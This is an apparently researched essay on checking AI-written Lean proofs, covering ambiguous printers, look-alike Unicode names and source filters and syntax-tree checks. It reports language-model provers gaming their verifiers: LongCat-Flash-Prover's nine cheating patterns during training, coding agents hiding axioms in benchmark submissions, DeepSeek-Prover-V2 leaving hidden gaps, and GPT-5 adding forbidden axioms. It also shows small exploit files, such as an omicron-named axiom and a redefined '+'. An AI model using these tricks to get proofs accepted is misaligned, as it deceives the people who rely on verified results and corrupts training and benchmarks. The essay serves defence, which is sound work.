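Adams wrote HOL Zero mainly to recheck proofs developed in other HOL systems. Its printer adds only the type annotations needed to avoid ambiguity. In the example with the one-element type, an annotation on one variable is enough, because the equation forces the other to have the same type. HOL logic also allows two different variables in one formula to have the same name but different types. Adams adapted HOL Zero's type inference so that it can tell them apart when it reads the formula back.

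A user can also ask HOL Zero for all its axioms, definitions and display settings, including how tightly each operator binds. Adams offers 100 dollars for any flaw found in its logic or display, and as of 2016 the most recent flaw on the published list dated from 2011. HOL Zero offers little help with finding proofs. Code running in the same session could also still replace trusted components, including the printer.

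Adams tested the approach on part of Flyspeck, the formal proof of Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to pack equal spheres. Most of that proof is in HOL Light, in scripts that mix proofs with the contributors' own programs. Adams recorded the inference steps of the main part and replayed them in HOL Zero, which took about six hours. The replay excluded the contributors' programs but carried over some of the project's display settings. These included numerous extra declarations about how operators bind, which Adams had to take into account when reading the final theorem. The replay added no axioms, and HOL Zero displayed the same theorem as HOL Light. Adams had worked on Flyspeck and so did not count this as an independent audit.

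Even an unambiguous printer can mislead. In a reply to Ken K., Adams imagined a system that prints "true" as "false" and "false" as "true", and swaps them back when it reads. Every printed formula reads back as the original, so the system is Pollack-consistent, yet its output is wrong wherever either word occurs. Adams calls the missing property faithfulness, which requires the printed text to mean what a reader will take it to mean. The equation parse(print(t)) = t cannot test for this, because it checks the printer only against the system's own parser.

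The theorem `squeezed` is a small example of the same thing. Inside its section, Lean reads `<` as `Nat.le` and prints `Nat.le` as `<`. A judge who copied the printed statement, compiled it at that point in the file and compared the result with the original would therefore find them identical.

Ken Kubota, R0's developer, reproduced Adams's scenario in a short script. The script removes the standard definitions of the symbols T and F, for true and false, and then gives the name F to the formula that defines truth. R0 allows this only if the user starts it with an explicit flag. In its normal mode, which loads the standard definitions first, users cannot remove a definition. Similarly, a Lean file cannot redefine a constant it has imported, but Lean does not protect symbols such as `<` in this way.

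### Look-alike letters

Some names differ only in characters that look the same on a screen. Jason Yuen's fake axiom, in the thread that Baliuka started, works like this:

```
axiom prοpext : False

theorem my_proof : 2 + 2 = 5 := prοpext.elim
```

The third letter of the axiom's name is a Greek omicron. `#print axioms my_proof` lists one axiom, `prοpext`, and a person who knows the three standard axioms will mistake it for one of them. Lean has printed the name correctly, and copying and pasting it gives the same axiom. As Yuen added, a computer can easily distinguish the omicron from a Latin o because they have different character codes.

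The same trick works in a statement. A submission can define a top-level `RiemannHypothesis` with an omicron in place of the "o". Lean treats this as a new name, so it reports no clash with Mathlib's. Writing `_root_` in front does not help, because the fake is also at the top level. A notation for a look-alike of `<` would not need a raised priority, since the standard symbol is a different character.

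Banning Greek letters would be impractical, because mathematicians use them constantly and Mathlib's files are full of type variables called `α` and `β`. Honest users also run into look-alike characters. Lean's sign for "divides", `∣`, is not the vertical bar on the keyboard, and a newcomer who types the wrong one may get a confusing error. A judge who suspects a substitution can type the name on the keyboard, search the file for it, and check whether the search finds the occurrence in the theorem.

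### Whether printers should resist malicious users

Isabelle's developers and users argued about this in January 2012. Schmalz, who was writing a thesis, asked on the Isabelle mailing list whether any prover offered stronger guarantees than Isabelle/HOL and whether the difference mattered in practice. Schmalz acknowledged in the question that a user could configure Isabelle to read "False" as "True" and so appear to have proved "False".

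Lawrence Paulson, Isabelle's original author, had often seen a project lose its value because its model did not fit reality, its axioms were wrong or it proved something beside the point, but had never seen a bug in a prover's logic do such damage. Adams agreed that users had bigger worries but did not think this justified ignoring the smaller ones. If formal proof became a business, companies would outsource proofs to contractors, and commercial pressure would tempt some contractors to exploit known weaknesses. Adams compared the situation to the 1970s and 1980s, when many people must have dismissed the danger of computer users exploiting security holes. Makarius Wenzel, one of Isabelle's main developers, replied that Isabelle's design would make such gaps easy to close if they mattered in practice, but that there were more important things to do.

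Pollack recommended independent checking. Readers would then need to worry only about the statements, the definitions behind them and whether the system had correctly captured the text. Adams pointed out that if the second system's printer has the same weakness as the first, for instance because neither distinguishes two variables with the same name, both systems will mislead the reader.

Paulson's observation still describes honest work well, and the mistranslated problems that Ammanamanchi and colleagues found in Lean benchmarks are the kind of fault Paulson had in mind. But it concerned people who had nothing to gain from a misleading theorem. Language models now fill the role of the contractor whom Adams predicted, because developers reward them for every proof that a checker accepts. "Not of practical relevance", though a reasonable judgement in 2012, is therefore a poor one for anyone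 judging unreviewed AI proofs.

A prover doesn't necessarily need a printer that nobody can fool. In a later discussion, Kubota held that a kernel should be sound even if its user is malicious. Kubota thought printers and parsers should ideally resist malicious users too, but that this was probably achievable only in less interactive systems such as HOL Zero and R0. People who develop proofs all day want to customize their notation, and the more freely they can do so, the less a reader can assume about the output.

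### Isabelle, Rocq and Lean today

Isabelle2025-2 still had a bug that could make a printed term read back as a different term. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (Kappelmann, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pair of constants, c and d, that can each have any type but in this term must both have type α. Isabelle printed the pair as `(c, d)` with no type annotation. When Isabelle reads that text back, type inference allows c and d to have different types, so the result is a more general term.

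The bug was in an algorithm by Smolka and Blanchette that decides which type annotations to print. Isabelle uses it, among other things, to print proofs found by its automated tool Sledgehammer, which users paste back into their files. The algorithm starts with an annotation at every position in the term and removes the unnecessary ones. To choose them, it uses the types that inference would find without any annotations. For the pair, these are α for c, β for d and α × β for the whole. The algorithm may remove an annotation only if every type variable at that position also occurs at another position that keeps its annotation. A single annotation on the whole pair covers both α and β, so the algorithm can remove the others but must keep this one. In Isabelle2025-2, a faulty shortcut removed it too.

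Kappelmann and colleagues corrected the shortcut and then defined correct printing exactly, which had not been done for this algorithm. The printed term must match the original except for its annotations, and type inference must recover the original types as its only most general solution. With Claude Opus 4.6 writing all the Isabelle code, they proved that the algorithm meets this definition and that no remaining annotation is superfluous. The proofs cover a simplified version without the small optimisations, one of which had contained the bug.

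Adams found ambiguous output in version 8.4 of Rocq, which was then called Coq. The system's separate checker, Coqchk, could confirm that a compiled proof was valid and list the names of the theorems and axioms, but it could not display what the theorems stated. Users can enter `Set Printing All` to make Rocq print terms without notations and with their implicit arguments.

Lean has similar options. One of them, `pp.analyze`, is off by default and adds annotations that should be enough for Lean to read the output back correctly. In the integer example above, `set_option pp.numericTypes true` is enough, because it makes Lean print the type of every numeral.

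These options deal with accidental ambiguity. They offer little protection from a submission that contains its own printing rules. An author can write such rules separately from any notation, and they take effect in every file that imports the submission. A judge who imports the submission into a clean file and runs `#check` may still see output produced by the submitter's code. A program that examines the compiled statement without turning it into text does not depend on those rules.

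## What automated provers have been seen to do

Lee, Jäckle and Yuen built their misleading theorems to show people what can go wrong. How much checking language models' proofs need depends on whether the models also produce such theorems. In December 2025, Rute still thought such exploits were rare. Several reports from 2026 address this question, and the most detailed describes a prover that began to cheat during training.

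### Reward hacking in LongCat-Flash-Prover

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes an open language model of the same name, with 560 billion parameters, that writes Lean statements and proofs. The team trained it partly by reinforcement learning. A program accepts or rejects each proof the model writes, and training reinforces whatever the program accepts.

In this case, the program checked only that the file compiled and that its target theorem matched the one in the problem. The model could edit everything around the theorem, because honest proofs often need helper lemmas and definitions. Around the 80th training step, the share of accepted proofs jumped. The team found that the model was using these edits to cheat. They added a stricter check that parses the source and looks for suspicious constructions, then resumed training from step 80.

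To measure the difference, they gave 1,024 training problems to two versions of the model, one that had kept cheating until step 100 and one from step 96 of the repaired run.

| Proofs that pass, out of 1,024 | Cheating model | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| File compiles | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| Target theorem also matches | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| File also passes the stricter check | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

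The cheating model appeared to solve almost every problem under the old tests, but the stricter check rejected 713 of its 999 accepted proofs (71%). It also produced far fewer valid proofs than the repaired model. This is unsurprising, because a contradictory hypothesis "proves" any theorem, so the model doesn't have to find a new proof for each problem. Training can spread such a trick quickly once it is rewarded.

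The old comparison of theorems removed only four of the cheating model's proofs, because it checked only the theorem itself and the model usually changed the code around it.

The stricter check also rejected 203 of the repaired model's 702 otherwise acceptable proofs. Training had resumed when the surge was already under way, so the model may have kept some of the cheating it had learned. Some of the rejected proofs may also have been harmless, because a check on source syntax can reject a proof for a construction it doesn't depend on. The figures come from training problems, and the LongCat team does not break them down by type of cheating. They show how much a prover can cheat when its rewards come from a checker with loopholes, but they don't measure how often provers cheat in general.

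### The nine patterns

The team sorted the cheating into nine patterns and illustrated them with problem B3 from the 2025 Putnam competition. In the problem, S is a non-empty set of positive integers, and whenever n is in S, so is every positive divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ. The problem is to determine whether S must contain every positive integer. It must, and the Lean theorem states this. Some of the examples contain comments explaining what "cheaters" can do, so they are probably tidied demonstrations rather than the model's raw output.

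| Pattern | What the submission does | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the theorem | Puts a trivial proposition under the original name | Statement |
| Adding global variables | Declares an extra hypothesis, such as a contradiction, before the theorem | Statement |
| Redefining background concepts | Gives a familiar name a new definition, such as a power function that always returns 0 | Statement |
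| Injecting local instances | Registers an instance under which every number divides every other | Statement |
| Tampering with prerequisites | Alters a definition that came with the problem, such as `year`, from 2025 to 15 | Statement |
| Introducing unproven assumptions | Declares a false axiom and derives the theorem from it | Proof |
| Early termination | Makes Lean stop reading before it reaches the theorem | Proof |
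| Bypassing safety checks | Exempts declarations from Lean's usual checks so that the argument can be circular | Proof |
| Changing syntax or compilation | Adds notation, macros or custom elaborators | Either |

The model used shadowing, substituted instances and contradictory variables, all of which people on the Lean forum had already thought of. It may have rediscovered them or picked them up from such discussions, which are public.

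The redefined power function, the divisibility instance and the altered year all make every positive integer count as a divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ. With the fake power function the difference is 0 − 0, with the altered year it is 15ⁿ − 15ⁿ, and every number divides 0. The divisibility instance defines divisibility so that it always holds. The condition on S then means that if S has any member, it contains every positive integer. That is the conclusion of the theorem, so the proof takes only a few lines.

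In the instance example, the theorem's text is identical to the original's, so a string comparison will show no difference.

In early termination, the file contains the right theorem, but Lean stops before reading it. Lean reports no error and never adds the theorem to the environment. A judge who only looks for error messages will therefore accept the file, but a program that looks up the compiled theorem by name will not find it.

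### Hidden axioms in submissions to a public benchmark

LongCat-Flash-Prover cheated during training, against a checker that its developers later repaired, but finished products have cheated too. Math Inc publishes *FormalQualBench*, a collection of Lean problems at the level of mathematics PhD qualifying exams. Each problem is a small file with the necessary definitions and one theorem without a proof.

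According to Xin and colleagues, two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode, submitted solutions that compiled but relied on code that interfered with elaboration. In one submission, for the Banach–Stone theorem, code that ran during compilation added an axiom that the source text did not openly declare, and the proof followed from that axiom. This is the invented-command trick from the previous section, but in real submissions, and the axiom list exposes it in the same way.

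Xin and colleagues do not report how many such submissions there were or what instructions the agents had received. The episode therefore shows that general-purpose coding agents sometimes do this on hard problems, but not how often. Math Inc's instructions are to check all proofs with Comparator in a sandbox and permit only the three standard axioms.

### Incomplete proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2

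A prover can also leave the statement unchanged, invent no axioms, and still get credit for a theorem it has not proved. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) tested three small provers on several benchmarks, using each for both sampling and tree search. In sampling, the model writes multiple complete proofs independently. In tree search, it also proposes intermediate goals, and the program directs further attempts towards those that look promising.

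Vamshi and Yang initially counted a proof as a success if it compiled and did not contain the word `sorry`, which Lean users write where a proof is missing. They then ran `#print axioms` on every successful proof and removed those that depended on `sorryAx`, the axiom that marks a gap. All the removed proofs came from one model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, on PutnamBench, a set of 659 competition problems.

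| Method and attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Removed | Solved after audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Sampling, 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search, 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search, 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

A bug in older versions of Lean let a proof-search tactic leave a gap in a proof without the usual warning. DeepSeek described its model's use of the bug, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues later traced at least three of DeepSeek's claimed proofs to it. They report that Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

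These theorems stated what the benchmark intended, but part of each proof was missing. A substituted instance is almost the reverse, with a complete proof of the wrong statement. All the removed proofs would have passed a statement comparison, but the axiom list was enough to find them.

The audit changed the ranking of the models. With tree search and 128 attempts, DeepSeek's model had apparently solved 44 problems, compared with 36 for Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a model of similar size. The audit reduced DeepSeek's count to 25 and left Goedel's at 36.

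Tree search produced more of these incomplete proofs than sampling did, but it also produced more proofs overall. At 128 attempts, the audit removed 44% of the successes from sampling and 43% of those from tree search. Vamshi and Yang do not blame the search procedure, and there is no reason to when the shares are so close. If a model already tends to write incomplete proofs, more searching produces more of them.

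The other two provers had no such proofs on any of the four benchmarks. However, the audit checked only for dependence on `sorryAx`, and Lee's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would have passed it.

### Evidence that cheating is rare

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for cheating and found little in their main experiments. They gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each problem has premises and a conclusion, and the model has to decide whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain given the premises. It writes the premises as Lean axioms and the conclusion as a theorem, then tries to prove the theorem or its negation.

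Axioms are a legitimate part of this task, and there is no trusted statement to compare the translation with, so a model could easily make a proof work by mistranslating a premise or adding one. Kim and colleagues call an error "gaming", regardless of intent, if it lets a proof compile that would have failed with a faithful translation.

In the main experiments, the model wrote the translation and the proof together. In one version, it could choose its answer freely. In another, the researchers ran each problem twice, demanding a proof that the conclusion was true and then a proof that it was false. Faithful translations should allow at most one of these proofs to succeed. A third version tempted the model to translate unfaithfully by hinting that a literal translation might not be enough and giving no example of a model admitting failure.

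The models usually gave up when they could not find a proof. When the researchers demanded a particular answer, the models reported failure in 40–76% of cases. When the models could choose their answer freely, 94–98% of their definite answers were correct. Kim and colleagues had another language model classify 124 errors from these experiments, and it labelled 95 as coming from faithful translations. Unfaithful translations made up 35% of the errors in the version with the hint, compared with 16% in the other two versions, but that 35% is only 17 cases.

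The result was different in a second setup, where the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem without proving anything. In a separate request, it then received this text and was asked for a proof, with an explicit instruction not to modify the axioms or the theorem. GPT-5 still added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, almost 12%. Kim and colleagues classified 105 of these cases and found that GPT-5 had assumed the conclusion in 59 of them.

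GPT-5 seems to have added axioms mainly when it was stuck. On most of the affected problems, it added them in some runs but not in others, and the runs with added axioms took more attempts on average (2.06 compared with 1.31). DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom in only one run. Its wrong answers usually came from errors in its original translation.

One problem shows both behaviours. A premise says that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion says that it won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a rule linking Tokyo to the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, failed to find a proof and added the conclusion as an axiom. It then answered "uncertain", even though its file compiled. DeepSeek-R1 gave the premise the same translation as the conclusion, after writing in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial".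 The researchers could find GPT-5's change by comparing the two versions of the file, but their automatic judge missed DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation.

Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming when the model does everything in one pass, and the data support this for two models from 2025 on short logic problems. They caution that they probably missed some unfaithful translations, especially where the final answer was right. They also note that the second setup may have encouraged cheating, because the model could not go back and fix a bad translation.

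The second setup, however, is more relevant to a judge with a trusted statement, because the prover must prove a statement that it cannot change, and sometimes it will fail. The 12% figure shows that an explicit prohibition is not enough, though it is not an estimate for mathematical provers in general. *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark for advanced mathematics, similarly instructs its solver not to modify target statements, introduce axioms or bypass proof checking. If the solver reports failure before it has used a tenth of its budget, it receives a message that it has not worked hard enough. This may well produce more proofs, but it also puts pressure on a solver that is stuck, as GPT-5 was when it added axioms.

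The other evidence that invalid proofs are rarely accepted comes from AXLE, which has served more than 500 million requests. Xin and colleagues report that they have not seen anyone in its production traffic get a false theorem accepted by adding declarations that the kernel never checked. However, AXLE does not recheck declarations, so it would not normally detect this. More direct evidence comes from a sample of 1,000 requests that they also ran through two stricter tools. They found no invalid proof that AXLE had accepted, but AXLE had accepted only 58 of the 938 submissions on which Comparator reached a verdict. With so few accepted proofs, the true rate of invalid ones among them could plausibly be as high as about 5%.

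The statement about traffic also does not cover every kind of cheating. Xin and colleagues consider attacks on the kernel check itself rare, but they list unfinished proofs, unsound axioms and incorrectly restated theorems as common failures in AI-generated proofs. AXLE checks for all of these common failures.

### Whether to assume an adversary

AXLE is designed for a "cooperating client", someone who wants to know whether a proof is valid and isn't trying to fool the service. It can therefore skip replay, the step in which a fresh kernel rechecks every declaration, and run much faster. Speed matters when a training run produces thousands of proofs at a time. Xin and colleagues recommend adding a stricter checker for adversarial or external code.

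The Lean Language Reference treats every unreviewed AI proof as malicious. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also want the strictest available verification, including in the reward signal during training.

Both sides agree that compiling is not enough, and both also compare the statement and inspect the axioms. Xin and colleagues also warn that a verifier that accepts gaps, unsound axioms or restated theorems would teach a model to game its reward. The two sides disagree about whether to add protection against attacks that nobody has yet seen in ordinary use.

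The LongCat case counts against relying on a checker's good record. The pass rate gave the team no reason for alarm until about step 80, and then the model quickly learned to exploit the checker. Past submissions are a poor guide to a model whose developers reward it for getting proofs past that checker, though they are a reasonable guide to provers that resemble earlier ones.

"Cooperating client" describes the person submitting the proof, not the model that wrote it. A researcher may sincerely want a valid proof and still submit one from a prover that has learned to produce files the checker accepts, whether or not the proof is valid. The LongCat team's model cheated even though the team had every reason to want honest proofs.

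The word "malicious" can mislead in the other direction, because it suggests a plan to deceive. GPT-5 assumed a conclusion and then declined to claim a proof of it. DeepSeek's prover left gaps that a bug in Lean concealed, and the audit does not show whether the model represented them as gaps. A judge can choose checks without knowing the model's motives, because the invalid proofs would have received credit either way.

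There is a strong case for using a trusted statement and an axiom check on any unreviewed AI proof, because provers have already produced the faults that these checks catch. Whether to add replay and a sandbox depends more on how much harm a mistake would do. They are easier to justify for a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, where a mistake is unacceptable and only one file needs checking. A filter for millions of training examples can let a few bad ones through, provided that it does not also set the reward.

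## Filtering source text and comparing parsed syntax

Checks on the text of a submission take the least compute and run none of the submitter's code, so a pipeline can apply them before Lean compiles anything. How well they protect the statement depends mostly on how much of the file the submitter may write.

### A proof body under the judge's own statement

The simplest defence is to ignore the submitter's copy of the theorem statement. Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, which compared 14 models on 100 problems. Their program looks for the proof in a model's reply, first in the format the prompt asked for, then in any block marked as Lean, and finally by searching for `theorem` or `lemma`. It extracts the proof body, the part after `:=`, and joins it to the dataset's own statement. This discards any change the model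 made to the statement, such as dropping a hypothesis or weakening the conclusion.

It also discards everything the model wrote above the theorem. The shadowed `sqrt`, Lee's replacement for powers and the notation that turns `<` into "less than or equal to" each depend on a command placed there. Without those commands, the judge's symbols keep their usual meanings and the three fake proofs fail to compile.

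The reason is easy to state precisely. Write elab(E, s) for the formal statement that Lean produces from the text s when its state, meaning the environment and the current grammar, is E. The submission has its own text s′ and state E′, and the judge wants

elab(E′, s′) = elab(E, s).

Inserting the body under the judge's statement makes s′ = s and E′ = E. The other checks in this section let the submitter write more of the file, so they inspect s′ and the commands that led to E′ for signs of a difference from s or E.

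The judge must also reject top-level commands in the proof body. The body arrives as text, and Lean ends a proof when it reaches a word that begins a new command, such as `theorem`. The rest of the text could then declare other things, which might affect whatever the judge's program runs next in the same file. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, ban such commands so that an agent cannot substitute an unrelated theorem. Their agent rewrites its own prompts, tools and workflow between generations, so its reports of success are weak evidence. Each attempt returns a success flag, a proof body and notes on the argument's structure. A fixed program outside the agent's control ignores the flag and recompiles the body under the task's statement.

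This protects the statement, but the proof still needs checking. The gaps that DeepSeek's prover left were inside proof bodies, and a tactic in a proof body can run arbitrary code while Lean compiles the proof. Klingner and colleagues write that their method guarantees Lean evaluates the exact target theorem. That claim is correct for attempts to rewrite or reinterpret the statement, but too strong for code that interferes with Lean itself.

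#### The cost for proofs with helper lemmas

A body-only rule also excludes separate helper lemmas, which long proofs usually have. The results in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* give some idea of how much this could reduce the number of problems a prover solves. With access to Lean and 32 attempts per problem, the model solved 10.4% of PutnamBench when it wrote each proof as a whole, and 28.9% when it first sketched the proof as a series of separate lemmas and then proved those. On the easier miniF2F problems, the same change raised the score only from 90.2% to 93.9%.

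These differences probably overstate the drawback of submitting only a proof body. Sketching changes how the model plans as well as how it lays out the file, and a body can state intermediate results with the command `have`. But separate lemmas are easier to work on. Xin and colleagues describe agents that take a difficult step out of a proof, prove it as a separate lemma and then reassemble the proof. A program could insert the finished lemmas into the body as `have` steps, though this becomes awkward when the proof needs its own definitions.

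A judge can also fix the statement in advance and let entrants write the rest. In SAIR Foundation's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, entrants write programs that decide whether one equation about a binary operation implies another and back each answer with a Lean proof. For each problem, the judge generates a file in which `Goal` stands for the required proposition. The submission imports that file, proves any lemmas it needs in up to 100,000 characters, and supplies a term called `submission` of type `Goal`. Lean elaborates `Goal` before it reads the submission's first command, so a new instance or notation in the submission cannot change it. Commelin recommended the same import order for Fermat's Last Theorem.

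The submission could still define another `Goal` in its own namespace. The judge therefore has to compare the type of `submission` with the original `Goal`, and the challenge requires the two to be definitionally equal. This comparison uses compiled terms and cannot be done by reading the source text.

### Banned words

Nearly every pipeline searches for `sorry`, and most also search for `admit`, which likewise leaves a gap in a proof. Klingner and colleagues found that these two words accounted for a large share of Claude Opus 4.7's failures. In those cases the model openly left a proof unfinished, and the filter only had to count it as a failure. The search does not detect hidden gaps, and it passed all the incomplete proofs that Vamshi and Yang later found in the results of DeepSeek's prover.

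SAIR Foundation bans nine words. Some stand for gaps in a proof, some run code during compilation or import, and some print messages. Matching these words takes care, and the judge's test suite has 24 cases for it. A search for the letters `admit` would reject a legitimate lemma called `admits_root`, while a search for whole words would miss a longer name that contains a banned word.

#### The "zero-trust" benchmark

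*zero-trust AI benchmark* (Hatfield, February 2026) announced a test of language models on 297 unsolved conjectures that Google DeepMind had collected in Lean. The program compiled each proof with warnings treated as errors, rejected any file containing one of 19 banned tokens, including `sorry`, `admit` and `native_decide`, and ran `#print axioms`. One proof passed, so Gemini 3 Flash appeared to have solved Green's Problem 24 in 178 seconds.

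Paul Lezeau replied that the model had proved only a trivial upper bound already in the literature, and that somebody had wrongly labelled the statement as open. Checking the Lean file could not have revealed that the label was wrong.

Baliuka, who had described the Riemann hypothesis scenario in 2023, objected that "zero trust" sounded much more watertight than banning some words and treating warnings as errors, and that the process would miss known ways of making Lean code appear to prove a theorem. Baliuka did not know of any language model that had used these methods to cheat on a benchmark, but thought one could, especially if developers trained it directly on a proof assistant's feedback, which is how LongCat's model learned to cheat.

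Commelin recommended Comparator, which Hatfield had not heard of. Hatfield agreed that the first version did not deserve its label. That version was suitable for non-adversarial AI output but did not cover redefinitions or the integrity of the statement. Hatfield planned to add Comparator to the next version.

The three tokens that Hatfield named were also largely redundant. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a later benchmark that accepts only proofs that pass Comparator, leaves such cases to the axiom check. Besides `sorryAx`, that check catches `Lean.ofReduceBool`, the axiom behind `native_decide`, which proves a claim by running compiled code. Since Hatfield's program listed the axioms anyway, banning these words mainly saved time. The program did not check the statement's meaning, and banning more words would not have fixed that.

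The toy cases use ordinary commands such as `def`, `open` and `instance`, which legitimate files also need. Treating warnings as errors might have stopped Lee's version of Fermat's Last Theorem, because Lean normally warns about a hypothesis that the proof never uses. The other two files have no unused hypothesis to trigger that warning.

### Banned constructs

A filter can instead ban the constructs that change what symbols mean. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gave a two-line example of what such a filter might look for:

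```
local instance instNatAdd : Add Nat := Nat.mul
theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := by rfl
```

Here `+` means multiplication, so the theorem states that 1 × 0 is 0. Rute reported that the file passes an ordinary build, `#print axioms` and lean4checker, a tool that rechecks compiled proofs with Lean's kernel. `#check` and `#print` still display `1 + 0 = 0`.

Oliver Dressler's *LeanParanoia* searches the source for constructs like this one. Its help text lists `local instance` and `local notation` among the patterns it rejects by default. Users can add patterns, allow particular ones or turn the source check off. The tool also inspects axioms and replays declarations through the kernel, but it has no trusted statement to compare with. Its documentation says that LeanParanoia cannot guarantee soundness and advises users to validate critical proofs with a tool that compares the submission with a reference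 file.

The two patterns would catch Rute's example, but they match none of the three toy files. Lee's file registers a non-local `instance`. The file that changes `<` uses `local infix`, a different way of declaring notation. The file with the fake `sqrt` declares neither instances nor notation. A judge could extend the ban to every instance, notation and macro, which would catch Lee's file and the changed `<`. To catch the fake `sqrt` as well, the filter would have to ban definitions or namespaces, or compare each new name with the names in the statement.

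Banning constructs also works only if they appear in the source text. In the Banach–Stone submission that Xin and colleagues describe, code that ran during compilation added the axiom, so searching the file for an axiom declaration would not have been enough.

### Comparing syntax trees

Unlike a text search, a parser can distinguish a command from the same word in a comment. It can also identify a theorem's conclusion and proof within a file. After the LongCat team discovered that their model was cheating, they wrote a small lexer and parser for Lean. The lexer splits text into names, symbols and keywords. The parser then arranges these in a syntax tree, where a theorem might have branches for its name, hypotheses, conclusion and proof. Their program builds trees for both the original problem and the submission, and checks that the two are consistent.

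Comparing only the theorems' syntax trees would not catch the toy cases, because in each one the judge can write the same theorem text as the submitter, and the trees will then match. The tree for `sqrt 4 = 4` records that a function called `sqrt` takes the argument 4, but not which function that name refers to. LongCat's original reward had this weakness.

The stricter program therefore also inspects the rest of the file. The team developed it by studying files from the cheating model, and each toy case matches one of the nine patterns they found. A parser can recognise the fake `sqrt` as a new definition whose name also appears in the statement, and the other two from the commands that introduce them.

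#### The syntax check as a training signal

The team used this check at several points in training. When they collected proofs to train on, they kept one only if it compiled without gaps and passed the legality check, as they call the tree comparison. In symbols, a proof p had to satisfy

V_syn(p) = PASS and V_leg(p) = 1,

where V_syn is the result of compiling the file and V_leg the result of the legality check. If every attempt at a problem failed, the model could revise the attempt with the fewest errors, using feedback from both tools. During reinforcement learning, the repaired reward no longer gave credit for a proof that the parser rejected.

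Cheating of the kinds the parser detects fell sharply. But the team also used the parser to measure the improvement, so any trick it misses counts as a valid proof both before and after the repair. If the model finds such a trick, training will still reward it. Checking a sample of accepted proofs against compiled statements would help show how often this happens.

### Identical text with different meanings

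The table shows how each check deals with the toy cases as written. The first row assumes that the judge also rejects top-level commands.

| Check | Fake `sqrt` | Replaced powers | Changed `<` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof body under the judge's statement | Catches | Catches | Catches |
| Hatfield's word list | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| The patterns `local instance` and `local notation` | Misses | Misses | Misses |
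| Ban on all instances, notation and macros | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| Syntax tree of the theorem alone | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| LongCat's check of the whole file | Pattern covered | Pattern covered | Pattern covered |

"Pattern covered" means the team lists this kind of cheating among those it looks for. The paper does not report how reliably the program detects each kind.

All the misses occur because Lean determines meaning only during elaboration, using the state E′ as well as the text. In *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, Eric Wieser replied to Patel (2025) that identical syntax can produce different terms even in honest files. Lean stores some parts of terms as auxiliary definitions, whose names can depend on what it compiled earlier. That difference is harmless, but neither the text nor the syntax tree shows whether a difference exists.

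A filter can't reliably predict what a statement means without knowing the effect of every earlier command, including those in imported files. A parser with a fixed grammar also has difficulty with files that add their own syntax. Running Lean itself would solve that problem, but the judge would then be executing the submitter's code, and avoiding that is one of the main advantages of a text filter. Once Lean has compiled the file, the judge might as well compare the resulting statements.

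### Honest proofs that filters reject

Filters also make the opposite mistake. Suppose a proof about Fibonacci numbers begins with

```
local notation "φ" => (1 + Real.sqrt 5) / 2
```

and uses `φ` in a dozen lemmas. If the symbol does not occur in the final theorem, this line has no effect on what the theorem states, yet a ban on local notation rejects the whole file. It would also reject Altenkirch's teaching material if Altenkirch had written the same declarations with `notation` instead of `prefix` and `infixl`. A ban on all instances is more damaging. An author who introduces a new algebraic structure normally has to register instances before using Lean's symbols and general lemmas for it.

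Even a ban on axioms makes sense only for the assembled file, not for intermediate ones. During tree search, LongCat's system presents already proved lemmas to the model as axioms, without their proofs, because this takes up much less of the model's memory. A ban would reject these working files even though the system has a proof of every lemma.

SAIR Foundation tests its judge for both kinds of error. Its 79 adversarial test cases include attempts to get around the rules and honest proofs that earlier versions had wrongly rejected. Without honest proofs among the tests, a developer who keeps tightening a filter may not notice that it rejects more of them.

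The harm done by rejecting a valid proof depends on the setting. In training, rejecting all local notation does little harm, because the model learns to write its expressions out in full. For a claimed solution to an open problem, rejecting a valid proof would be a serious mistake, so a suspicious construct should prompt a closer check, not automatic rejection.

### Where filters are still useful

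Speed used to be a stronger argument for filters. In the thread *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025), Henrik Böving, who develops Comparator, said that Comparator needed 20 seconds to check one recent proof on a single processor core. He guessed that training would need a check that takes a second or less. Jannis Limperg explained that expensive graphics processors stand idle while a batch of proofs is checked. But Xin and colleagues have since reported that their service typically verifies a proof in well under a second, including a comparison of the compiled statement, and that this check adds little to compilation time. A training pipeline that already compiles every proof therefore has little reason to compare only syntax trees.

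It still makes sense to discard a file containing `sorry` before compiling it. A word filter can also tell an honest prover which tactic is forbidden, so that it can try again straight away. Patel ran several coding agents on Lean problems and checked the results with SafeVerify, a community tool that compares a submission with a reference file. Of 371 solutions that compiled, SafeVerify rejected 39, mostly because they used the `native_decide` tactic. Some uses were innocuous, such as computing that the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92 is 2, but in one Putnam problem the agent had the computer count all the possibilities and wrote no other proof. Patel thought that a simple instruction would have prevented this.

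Filters can also enforce requirements that the formal statement does not express. SafeVerify's author, who posts as GasStationManager, wanted submitted functions to run as programs but had found no robust way to check this in Lean. As a workaround that the author called a hack, SafeVerify banned `implemented_by`, which substitutes different code when a program runs, and `noncomputable`, which marks definitions that Lean cannot turn into a program.

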